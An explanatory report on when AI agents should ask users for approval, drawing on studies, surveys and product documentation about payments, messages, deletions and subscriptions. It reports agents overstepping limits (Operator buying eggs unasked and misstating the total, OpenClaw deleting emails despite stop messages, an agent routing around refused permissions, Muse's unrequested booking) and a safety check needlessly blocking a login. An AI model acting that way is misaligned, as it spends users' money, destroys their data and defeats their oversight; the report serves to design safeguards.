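# When AI agents should ask for approval: which actions users consider high risk, and how the frequency of asking affects trust

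## What an approval gate is and where one can be placed

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by acting in software, for example by clicking, typing, calling tools or running commands. People now use agents to shop, send email and manage accounts. An approval gate is a point in a task where the agent must wait for the user's approval before carrying out an action. The approval prompt is the message shown at that point, which describes the action and lets the user allow or deny it. Requiring approval for every action makes an agent tiresome to use, but an agent with no gates can spend money or delete files without asking. Designers therefore need to know which actions people want to approve and how repeated prompts affect their attention and trust.

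In February 2025, Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in its own web browser, bought eggs without asking its user for approval. Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he had asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, which also let it use the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid $31.43 in total, including delivery, fees and a tip. It reported the purchase afterwards, with a wrong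 total of $19.68.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, since it should ask before any significant or irreversible action, including purchases. Though the sum was small, the case is a clear example of overreach, an action by the agent that goes beyond what the user asked for, because almost everything before the payment was legitimate. An agent often has to fill a cart and open a checkout page just to find out what delivery costs, and from there it can buy the eggs with one more click.

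### How an agent acts, step by step

OpenAI describes the model behind Operator as working in a loop. The model receives a screenshot of the browser, reasons about the next step using earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. This repeats with a new screenshot each time until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user's input.

In Microsoft's instructions for developers who build on a model that operates a computer, the model only requests an action, such as moving the mouse. The developer's own code executes the action and sends back a picture of the result. Agents that call tools work the same way, with the model requesting an operation such as "read this email" or "transfer these funds" and other software performing it. An approval gate can be placed between the request and its execution.

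The gap matters more as agents work longer without anyone watching. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that the agent mode in OpenAI's browser tended to stop after a few minutes when the outlet tested it in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI released a tool that it said could work on a project for hours.

### One shopping task

A single errand is enough to compare the possible designs. A user asks an agent to buy a household product online and email the receipt to a flatmate who shares the cost. Two properties of each step matter: whether it has an external side effect (a change beyond the current page or session) and whether it is reversible (the user can undo its effects easily and completely).

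| Step | Change outside the session | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the product | None | Nothing to undo |
| Add it to the cart | None of consequence, though the shop may save the cart | Yes, by removing it |
| Enter the address | The shop receives personal data once the agent submits the form | Only in part: the user can correct the address but cannot make the shop forget it |
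| Accept or decline a subscription | None if the agent declines; a recurring charge if it accepts | Usually by cancelling, perhaps after a first payment |
| Pay | Money leaves the account and the shop starts on the order | Sometimes, if the shop cancels or refunds |
| Email the receipt | Another person receives a message | No |

The address row is hard to classify. Entering an address costs nothing and most shoppers would do it without a thought, but nobody can fully take back the disclosure. The subscription is hard to classify for a different reason, because the harmless choice and the expensive one are two buttons on the same page.

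### Where approval can be asked

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) catalogued the design choices for computer use agents in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*. They reviewed eleven existing agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and then checked the catalogue in sessions with 20 users, in which a researcher played the agent. The paper opens with a designer who cannot decide whether a coffee-ordering agent should ask for input often, send a summary at the end, or do something in between.

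**Per-action approval** puts a gate before every action. The shopping task then produces at least six prompts, and dozens if the software counts each click and keystroke as a separate action. Operator would have needed Fowler's approval to scroll down the page as well as to buy the eggs.

**Approval of selected actions** lets the agent search and add to the cart freely, and stops it before it accepts a subscription, pays or sends the receipt. This is much closer to what a person would expect of a human assistant, but the system has to identify which actions need approval, and adding to a cart and paying are both clicks on a button. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, does this in two stages (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Developers first label each type of action. Scrolling is labelled as never irreversible, so it runs without approval. Uploading a file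 is labelled as always irreversible, so the user gets a prompt. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe irreversible", so a second language model judges whether that particular click needs approval.

In **plan approval**, the user approves the agent's intended steps once, before it starts. For the shopping task, the user might see "compare prices at these shops, buy the cheapest, email the receipt", and could strike out "buy" if they only wanted to compare. In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the plan, the agent doesn't begin until the user accepts it, and a change of plan needs a new approval. Mozannar and colleagues give an example in which the agent proposes to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer officially sells it. The user can correct that in a few seconds at the planning stage. A plan cannot include anything the agent has yet to find out, such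 as the delivery fee or the subscription offer that pops up at checkout.

**Checkpoints** are pauses during the task for the user to check whether the work so far is correct. In the shopping task, a sensible place for one is after the agent has filled the cart and before it pays. The user can then see the actual product and total and remove a wrong item at no charge, whereas a checkpoint just after payment would be far less useful.

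**Asking only at the end** suits tasks that change nothing outside the session, such as a price comparison. For a purchase, it works only if the agent waits for approval before paying. Otherwise the user learns of the order after the agent has spent the money, as Fowler did, and the agent's report may be wrong.

With **standing rules**, the user decides before the task starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied rules that let the user choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole type of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Setting spending to "never" would have prevented the egg purchase without a prompt, but it would also have made the shopping task impossible. "Allow" would have let the purchase through, and "ask" would have prompted the user at payment. A standing rule therefore avoids a prompt during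 the task only if the user is willing to choose "allow" or "never".

All these designs leave the decision with the user. In automated review, a model instead classifies each action as one to allow, block, or pass to the user. A reviewing model that compared the request "find the cheapest eggs" with a click on the order button might well have detected the mismatch, though it can also make mistakes.

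### Approval, clarification and checking

Many of an agent's pauses are for something other than approval. *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, published by AARP, the American association for older people, describes two kinds of pause that a reporter saw when Operator filled a grocery order. Operator asked whether a different brand of plant-based hot dogs would do, which was a request for clarification because the agent lacked a fact about the user's wishes. When the order was ready, it waited for permission to pay. This was a request for approval, because the agent knew what to do but lacked the authority to do it. An agent that treats the user's answer about brands as permission to place the order has made a serious error, even if it buys the right brand.

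Checking finished work is another separate activity, as an example in Fowler's column shows. He asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. Fowler checked the browser window and saw that the price was listed as "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was already paying. Operator had missed the minus sign. No approval gate would have caught this error, because Operator had not proposed an action. If it had then proposed switching plans, the approval prompt might well have repeated the error, and Fowler could have approved the switch by relying on the agent's description.

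The distinction between approval prompts and requests for information matters when counting interruptions. Fowler said one of Operator's biggest limitations was that it constantly paused to ask for information, such as passwords. Fewer approval prompts would not have removed those pauses. Magentic-UI has separate mechanisms for asking clarifying questions, getting approval for actions and verifying the final answer.

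### Why an instruction to ask is weaker than a gate

Some agents ask for approval only because an instruction tells the model to, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation. The model usually follows this instruction. With an enforced gate, the software that executes actions does not run one until the user answers, regardless of what the model has read, forgotten or concluded.

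Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into the difference in February 2026. She had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, to go through a small test inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She then had it work on her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the agent began deleting mail quickly. A screenshot shows her messaging it for three minutes, starting with a puzzled question and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

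Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software condenses the earlier part of the record. She said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this and that her instruction was lost in the process, but that she had not worked out the whole cause. A lost instruction also doesn't by itself explain why the agent kept going despite her later messages. The same instruction had worked on the test inbox for weeks, and nothing in those weeks could have shown her that it would fail on a larger one. Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. If that rule was only more text for the model to read, it was another instruction that the model could fail to follow.

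OpenClaw's security documentation calls guardrails in a system prompt "soft guidance only" and assigns hard enforcement to controls outside the model. One of these is a gate on commands, which OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes. The gate's settings are stored in a file on the computer that runs the commands, so compaction cannot change them. If the user has chosen "always", every command waits for an answer, and a denied command does not run. The software also denies a command by default if it cannot show a prompt, and it rejects a command that changes after the user has approved it. Yue's screenshot shows that the deletions were sent as commands of this type, so a gate set to "always" should have held them. However, OpenClaw's documented default for a single trusted user is to run commands without approval prompts, which its makers call intentional. With that default, no gate enforces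 a request in the chat to confirm first.

Operator's confirmations also depended on the model. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces the text that told the model to seek confirmation before "the final step of any task with external side effects". For a later version, OpenAI added training on when to confirm and when to refuse. In its safety document for that version, OpenAI says it will "aim to have the model ask" before a purchase or an email, and reports a test of the model's confirmations. Training can make the model very reliable at asking, but it will still sometimes fail to ask, and nothing described in these documents would then stop a payment.

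Enforcement can fail if the software does not recognise the action it is meant to stop. Yan built a gate between the agent and its tools that uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, then applies the user's rules before passing a request on. On 100 unseen tools from a deliberately difficult set, the gate's main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time. When it confidently mislabels a tool, it applies the wrong rule. Broad permissions cause a similar problem. A user who lets the agent run a mail program freely so that it can search the inbox has also let it delete messages, unless the rule distinguishes searching from deleting.

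### The two ways a gate can fail

An approval gate can interrupt the user unnecessarily. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI was ordering groceries with ChatGPT agent, which absorbed OpenAI's Operator in July 2025, when an automated safety check blocked the supermarket's login page because its address contained long strings that looked like secrets. The writer told the agent to let him log in, and the order went through. He only had to send one extra message, but frequent interruptions take time and may also lead people to give later prompts less attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

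The opposite failure is not asking when approval is needed, which is how Fowler lost $31 and Yue lost a large part of her inbox. The two errors are hard to compare because needless prompts slightly inconvenience every user on every task, while missing prompts cause rare but serious harm. Reducing one can also increase the other. In response to the egg purchase, OpenAI promised "stricter confirmation requirements". Those should mean fewer unrequested purchases, but unless the agent also gets better at telling a purchase from a price check, they will mean more prompts for people who are only looking.

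## What people say they want to approve: interviews, observed sessions and surveys

Researchers have studied which actions people consider risky by watching people hand tasks to an agent, interviewing people who use agents at work, and surveying the public about letting an agent spend money. In most of these studies, people want to approve payments. There is much less evidence about messages, and especially about subscriptions.

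### Watching people use a simulated agent

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, observed 20 Apple employees, who each typed requests into a chat window and watched an agent carry them out on a website. Participants learned only at the end that the agent was really a researcher in another room using the mouse and keyboard. This setup, called a Wizard-of-Oz study, let the researchers choose when the agent would fail or do something risky.

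Half the participants looked for holiday accommodation on Airbnb and half shopped on Apple's website. Some requests were ambiguous, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several towns share. In other tasks the agent kept searching for an option it could not find, or chose the wrong dates. Each group also had one risky task. In the Airbnb group, the agent had to pay for the reservation. In the shopping group, the user wanted advice about a warranty and the agent opened a chat with customer service. So only ten people saw an agent about to spend money, and a different ten saw one about to contact a stranger.

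Participants wanted to approve these actions:

- **Payments and irreversible purchases.** One participant did not want the agent to press the buy button for anything that could not be cancelled without asking first.
- **Calls and chats with other people.** A participant found the prospect of a voice call "a bit scary" and wanted the agent to ask whether it was a good time. Participants said the agent should hand back control before communicating with anyone, even if the user had stepped away.
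- **Account changes.** One participant wanted to approve creating an account, logging in, changing personal information and anything destructive, and wanted the agent's plan to point out these steps in advance.
- **Access beyond the browser.** One participant expected a separate request before an agent turned on the microphone.

Participants saw little point in approving steps without consequences. One did not want to be told that the agent was clicking the only button on a page. Another wanted no contact until the last click, and was happy for the agent to log in and add a payment method first. A third thought people would stop hesitating over small payments, such as for a pizza, once the agent had got a few right. Participants also pointed out that the agent would save them little time if they had to follow every step.

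Participants disagreed about whether they should have to approve logging in. One engineer in the Airbnb group wanted to approve it, while another wanted to hear nothing before the final click. Some participants wanted to see a plan every time, to check that the agent had understood them, while others wanted one only for long, unfamiliar or risky tasks. Familiarity could matter more than the stakes. One participant did not consider registering a bus card risky, but would still want the agent to go step by step because they had never done it before and could not tell what might go wrong.

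Nobody in the published findings mentions sending email, taking out a subscription or adding an item to a cart. The participant who wanted no prompts until the last click would presumably not want one for the cart either. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that some consumers are comfortable with an agent filling a cart by itself, but that the vast majority of them would not let it go on to pay. Payment is a sensible point to ask for approval, since a cart is easy to change. Agents often fill carts wrongly, but a check before payment deals with that better than a prompt for each item.

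Cheng and colleagues do not count how many people held each view, so the study shows which concerns exist but not how common they are. The 20 participants were also unusual, since 14 were engineers, all had some prior exposure to agents, and they were talking to researchers from their own employer. The study closely matches the catalogue by Liang and colleagues described earlier, which also drew on eight practitioners and 20 users. The two papers probably report the same sessions, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

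### What software practitioners allow and refuse

Software developers have much more experience of real approval prompts, because coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Fourteen of them used such tools daily. The researchers then turned the interview findings into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight of these had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about permissions. They said how they would treat various requests compared with other permission requests:

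| Request or condition | Answer | Share of 107 practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82% |
| Access has a clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81% |
| Delete files | Less likely to grant | 69% |
| Request does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67% |
| Delete files | Would never grant | 23% |
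| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 59% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 62% |

Most practitioners are wary of deletion, but only about a quarter rule it out. Approval prompts suit an action like this because the right answer depends on what the agent is about to delete. For personal data, most chose a flat refusal, so a standing rule of "never" would serve them better than a prompt. The figure for email should be read with care because these practitioners were thinking of coding tools, which seldom have any reason to read a mailbox. Someone who uses an agent to sort their email has already granted that access and must instead decide what the agent may do with it.

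Whether a deletion could be undone affected how the interviewees judged it. One relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. An agent had once asked to delete this person's entire C drive. When a deletion was justified, this interviewee preferred to do it by hand. Salerno and colleagues recommend that an approval prompt state whether the user can undo the action and how, because deleting a file is much riskier without a backup.

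Practitioners were happier to grant access to one folder than to a whole machine, and they also asked whether the action made sense for the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had permission for every edit but still overreached. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An approval gate that sorts requests only by type of action would not catch either problem.

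The researchers recruited survey respondents through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. The sample also differs greatly from the general public. Its main value is that respondents described prompts they had faced themselves.

### Letting an agent spend money

Many companies have surveyed consumers about shopping agents, but most have a commercial interest in the results. The strongest independent evidence is the *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) by Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 4,073 US adults for it in September and October 2025. The respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by randomly selecting households, which makes the sample more representative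 than one drawn from a panel of volunteers.

The survey asked how comfortable people would be with an agent doing five things "without needing your approval each time". Buying routine products or services when they were running low or due for renewal made 64% uncomfortable, including 39% who were very uncomfortable. Discomfort was highest for applying for a loan or credit card, at 74%. Even moving money between the user's own accounts to avoid fees made 57% uncomfortable. Only 1% said they had ever used an agent in financial services, and most of those described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection, so nearly everyone was judging something they had never tried.

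*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. The share was 65% among Boomers, 52% among Gen X, 47% among Gen Z and 34% among Millennials, and it was higher among women (56%) than men (43%).

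These respondents were asked about purchases they had requested, not ones an agent made without being told to. Their main worries included a scammer getting into the agent or their accounts, and the agent sharing their personal or financial information. An approval prompt before payment does little for someone who does not want the agent to have their card number at all.

Accenture, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries for its report *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 74% would tell an agent to do a specific task, such as reordering a product; 32% would let it choose what to buy within limits but would approve the choice before payment; and only 9% would let it start and complete purchases by itself. The 9% figure shows that most people still want to approve the payment, even though 74% would trust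 a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them.

Other companies' surveys reached the public through the trade press. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports one by Croud, a marketing agency. Chain Store Age covers research by Radial, a logistics company that serves retailers, and Chain Store Age also covers a survey by the payment network Visa. The polling company Ipsos publishes its own results in Wilson (2026), in *Shopping with AI*, a paper of advice for brands and retailers. Its US figures come from a February 2026 poll of 1,500 adults, according to Practical Ecommerce. The results vary enormously with the question:

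| Who ran the survey | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Croud | Letting AI buy something without approval of that transaction | 69% would allow it |
| Visa | Letting AI spend any amount without approval | 60% would not allow it |
| Radial | Approval before any purchase goes through | 53% would require it |
| Ipsos | Giving AI full purchasing autonomy | 15% would give it |
| Accenture | An agent that starts and completes purchases within set limits | 9% are open to it |

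Some of the spread arises because the surveys asked about different things. Someone who would let an agent reorder batteries can answer yes to Croud's question and still refuse the full autonomy that Ipsos asked about. But Croud and Visa asked nearly opposite questions. If 69% would let AI buy something without approval, only about 31% should refuse to let it spend any amount, and Visa found twice as many. The two companies may have surveyed different people or introduced the question differently. Either way, no single percentage can be taken as the share of people who want to approve payments.

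Comparisons within one survey are safer, because the same people answered both questions. Ipsos asked 7,954 people in 15 countries, all of whom had heard of AI tools, about shopping tasks. Of these, 52% would not let AI purchase items automatically, but only 35% ruled out having it watch prices and buy when they dropped. In both cases the agent pays without asking for approval. More people probably accept the price watch because the user has already chosen the product.

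### Why people call an action risky

PYMNTS's *Shoppers Are Ready for AI to Steer the Cart* reports that 95% of consumers have at least one concern about agents that shop, from buying the wrong item to identity theft. Because nearly everyone has some concern, this figure cannot help a designer decide which actions should require approval. Designers can learn more from how answers change with the amount of money, the chance of a refund or the involvement of other people.

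People want more control over AI purchases as the amount rises. In the US poll, Ipsos asked 557 people who would let AI buy things, depending on the product or cost, how much it could spend. 22% set the limit under $10, 26% under $50, 23% under $100 and 16% under $250, while 8% would allow $250 or more. So nearly half of even this fairly willing group would want a prompt before a $60 purchase. Wilson presents the same 48% as the share who would allow purchases under $50, which is probably too low. The answers add up to 95%, which suggests that each person picked one limit, and people who picked higher limits would allow those purchases too.

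A spending limit cannot detect overreach, though. Fowler's $31 egg order would have passed a $50 limit.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), from the research arm of the Japanese online fashion company ZOZO, looked more closely at single purchases. Fifteen people, including two of the paper's authors, played a shopper whose profile they had been given and judged 270 possible purchases of clothes or hotel stays. For each one, they chose whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. The researchers started from a case in which the product suited the shopper and could be returned, the price was normal and the information was complete. They then changed one factor at a time.

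Even in the favourable case, 33 of 63 answers were "confirm first" and four were "don't buy". Many people therefore still want to approve the payment when the agent has chosen a good product.

The participants also disagreed a great deal, mostly because they reacted differently to price. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement was personal taste rather than carelessness. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers could predict whether that person would allow other automatic purchases, with a median accuracy of 79%. A single threshold for everyone would annoy some users and alarm others. But no participant saw the same case twice, so the researchers could not check how stable each person's answers were.

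The participants agreed most about reversibility. Retail Dive reports that in a survey by the marketing firm RTB House, 42% of US Millennials said they would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return them within seven days. More than half declined even with that guarantee, and without it the share who would agree fell to about a third.

Consumer Reports found that people value being able to undo an action about as much as approving it. When asked what would make them more comfortable with agents making financial decisions, 45% of respondents chose being able to approve each action and 43% chose being able to undo any action easily. That difference isn't meaningful, since the survey's margin of error was about two percentage points. A reliable undo button might well replace a prompt for some users and actions, but it would help only if the user noticed the mistake in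 time.

**Other people.** The Apple participants wanted to approve a call or chat before it began, partly because the user might have to join a live conversation straight away, which an email does not require. In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,126 US adult citizens, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without human oversight. That was among the highest figures for any task in the poll, but the tasks also included flying a passenger plane and firing weapons.

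None of these studies asked people whether they wanted to approve an email before an agent sent it. The case for requiring approval rests on the Apple participants' reaction to live conversations, YouGov's minority of 28%, and the fact that a sender cannot take back a message someone else has read. The case is strong, but nobody has measured how it varies between a note to a flatmate and a letter to an employer.

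People who worry about their private data often want to keep it from the agent altogether. In SEON's survey, only 15% would share financial information with an agent, and 32% would share nothing. One participant in Apple's study never wanted an agent to open their health app. A permission that the user sets once, before the task, addresses this worry better than a prompt during it, because by the time an agent asks to submit a form, it has usually already read what is in it.

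Direct evidence gives little support for the idea that people see subscriptions as especially risky, even though one click can lead to years of charges. McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy* reports that 47% of European consumers are uncomfortable letting AI manage recurring purchases automatically. This is no higher than SEON's figure for a single requested purchase, though the two surveys covered different populations. In Accenture's survey, people were most willing to delegate purchases of recurring services such as insurance, phone contracts and utilities. For these, 12.5% were open to full autonomy, compared with 7.0% to 8.6% for other types of purchase. An interviewee in the same study wanted to delegate routine shopping because they found it boring.

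All these questions concern recurring purchases in general or services that people already have. Consumer Reports came closest to asking directly about renewals, but its question also covered restocking household goods, so the answers cannot be separated. None of the surveys asked about a new subscription that an agent is offered at checkout while buying something else. The need for approval in that case is inferred from the findings on payments and overreach, because the agent would be spending money on something the user never requested. That inference is sound, but it does not justify a prompt before every renewal of an existing subscription.

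### What people cannot say about the tenth prompt

In nearly all these studies, people gave opinions about approval prompts without having to answer many of them. The 45% who told Consumer Reports that approving each action would make them more comfortable did not have to spend time doing it. Radial's respondents were more selective. Of these, 53% would require approval before a purchase, but 34% said they would let an AI assistant act only if they approved each action. The Apple participants met one risky step in a single session, too short for them to tire of being asked. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask" before they had answered any of the resulting prompts.

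The software practitioners had answered many permission requests, and their accounts of how carefully they did so were not very consistent. Although 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 48% said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true rates of carelessness are probably higher, since people are often reluctant to admit it.

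In the interviews, one practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third, with three hours left to deliver some work, read nothing and only tested whether the result ran. Yet 77% of the survey respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. If so, people save their attention for the prompts that matter most, but the survey cannot show whether they still do this when a dangerous request follows a long run of harmless ones.

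Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some agents could use a person's past answers to decide what to allow in future. If that person clicked "allow" 50 times because a deadline was close, the agent would stop asking about actions the person had approved without really considering them.

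## How products and researchers sort actions by risk

An agent can stop before a payment only if the system detects that the next click will make one. Companies and researchers have written sets of rules that sort actions by whether they need the user's approval. Nearly all of these sets require approval for payments, messages and deletions. Most don't require it for adding an item to a cart, and hardly any mention subscriptions.

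### Two sets of instructions

The simplest rules are instructions to the model that runs the agent. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied web agents for blind and low-vision people. To stop their test agent from placing orders or deleting documents without asking, they gave it a safety prompt from a public collection. The prompt has the same rule as the Operator prompt described earlier, which is that the model should ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. It should not ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

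This rule depends on where an action comes in the task as well as on what it does. An online order can take dozens of clicks, but only the last one places it, so the user gets one prompt. The rule is harder to apply to an errand with two external side effects. The shopping task from the first section ends with emailing the receipt, so a literal reading would put the prompt there, after the agent had already paid. Because the rule's examples include purchases, a model that reads it sensibly will also ask before paying, but it has to treat the errand as two tasks.

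Mozannar and colleagues published the instructions for the second model in Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which judges ambiguous actions such as clicks. The model reads the proposed action along with the history of the task, and requires approval if the answer to any of four questions is yes:

- Could the action have real consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
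- Does it affect privacy, the integrity of data or the state of the system?
- Could it affect other people or outside organisations?

Actions that need approval include typing sensitive information and clicking a button that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase. Entering an ordinary search query does not need approval. If the model is unsure, it is supposed to require approval.

The two sets of instructions therefore treat doubtful cases differently. The first exempts intermediate steps as a group, while the second tells the model to ask about any step that might matter. For example, typing a home address into a checkout form is an intermediate step under the first set, but under the second it could lead to two prompts, one for typing sensitive information and one for submitting the form. The second set doesn't mention carts. Its four questions probably wouldn't require approval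 for adding an item to a cart, but on many shopping sites the "add to cart" button technically submits a form, so a cautious model might ask anyway.

### What consumer agents ask about in late 2026

OpenAI's basic rule has changed little since Operator, though the company has withdrawn Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser on a remote computer.

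According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. It needs separate permission to visit a new website, and the user can grant this in advance. The agent still asks before making a booking or payment on an allowed site, so a user can let it browse a shop without also approving purchases.

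ChatGPT's desktop app can also use tools that a website provides directly to agents. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists the activities that need confirmation as sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages. It lists updating a shopping cart only as an ordinary task a user might request. For sensitive information, ChatGPT asks immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the task.

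For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing, including reading |
| Allow read actions | Read, but not make changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read and make low-risk changes |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, making a purchase, and creating, editing or deleting a file. It is less strict with site tools, where it treats editing a document as an ordinary task. An approval prompt may include a button labelled "Allow low-risk actions". Pressing it approves the action on screen and sets a standing rule for later ones, so a hurried user who meant to approve only one action could change the setting by mistake.

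Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, require stronger approval for payments. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check. The check can be a face or fingerprint scan, which an agent cannot supply even if it wrongly concludes that it has permission. Wallet was at first only for US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI extended it to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time.

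GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes a similar rule for Meta's agent Muse. Meta says each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. But a stated rule is weak evidence of how an agent behaves. Four days before that article, PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported complaints from Meta employees that Muse had taken actions they had not requested, including a booking. Either the rule failed, or it covers purchases but not every kind of booking.

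Some companies' agents ask for approval for a much wider or narrower range of actions. *Safety and approvals*, from the French developer Mistral AI, says its agent asks before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system. Taken literally, that includes adding an item to a cart in a connected shop. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that when Claude is used in a side panel of the Chrome browser, it screens its own actions by default and pauses only for those it judges to need approval. Users who want to review every action have to change the setting.

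### Sorting actions into three levels

Phrases such as "hard to reverse" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tried to make the judgement testable with a dataset of actions on real websites, each labelled with one of three levels of risk:

- **SAFE** actions have only trivial effects, which the user can undo at once. Examples are following a link, using a search bar and typing a review without submitting it.
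- **LOW** actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone. Examples are logging out, changing the language and adding an item to a cart.
- **HIGH** actions have significant or irreversible consequences, and may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risk. Examples are sending an email, posting a public review, scheduling a test drive and deleting an account.

Payments count as HIGH risk because of the financial risk. The definitions don't mention subscriptions. A subscription that charges the user every month should be HIGH for the same reason, but a free trial that the user can cancel at any time could count as LOW.

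To build the dataset, trained annotators who had passed a qualification test each explored a website for up to an hour, looking for actions that change something. They recorded each action and its label, and the software saved a screenshot. To avoid causing harm, they carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was. They could revise a label after seeing what happened. Anything they left unmarked on a page was labeled SAFE by default. Three reviewers then checked the labels.

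The dataset covers 193 websites and, by the paper's count, 4,939 actions, although the totals for the three levels (1,564 SAFE, 2,284 LOW and 1,108 HIGH) add up to 4,956. More than a fifth of the actions are HIGH, which is surely a far larger share than an agent meets in ordinary browsing, because the annotators were searching for actions with consequences. The labels record what professional annotators expected each action to do. Nobody asked people who use agents which actions they would want to approve.

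In the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, the user chooses the level at which the agent must stop. A user who sets it at HIGH gets a prompt for the payment only, while setting it at LOW adds prompts for the cart and for changing the language.

Several of these schemes draw on the same paper, *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2025), which classified actions in mobile apps by their impact and by whether the user can reverse them. Mozannar and colleagues say it inspired the instructions for Magentic-UI's guard, and Yan adapted its ideas for the standing rules described earlier. Its dataset is also the only earlier one in Zheng and colleagues' comparison that labels single actions instead of whole tasks. Because the schemes agree partly as a result of this shared source, their agreement is not independent evidence that the categories are right.

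The table compares four of the schemes on the actions this report follows.

| Action | Safety prompt used by Peng and colleagues | Guard by Mozannar and colleagues | Site tools, OpenAI | Labels by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | Don't ask | Not named | Not on the list to confirm | LOW |
| Submit an address | Not named | Ask | Ask | Not named |
| Start a subscription | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
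| Pay | Ask | Ask | Ask | HIGH, by definition |
| Send an email | Ask | Ask | Ask | HIGH |
| Delete data | Ask | Ask if hard to undo | Ask | HIGH for an account |

None of the four mentions subscriptions. A model that follows these rules has to infer that a subscription is a kind of purchase, and it may not do so when the subscription is a small box on a page about something else.

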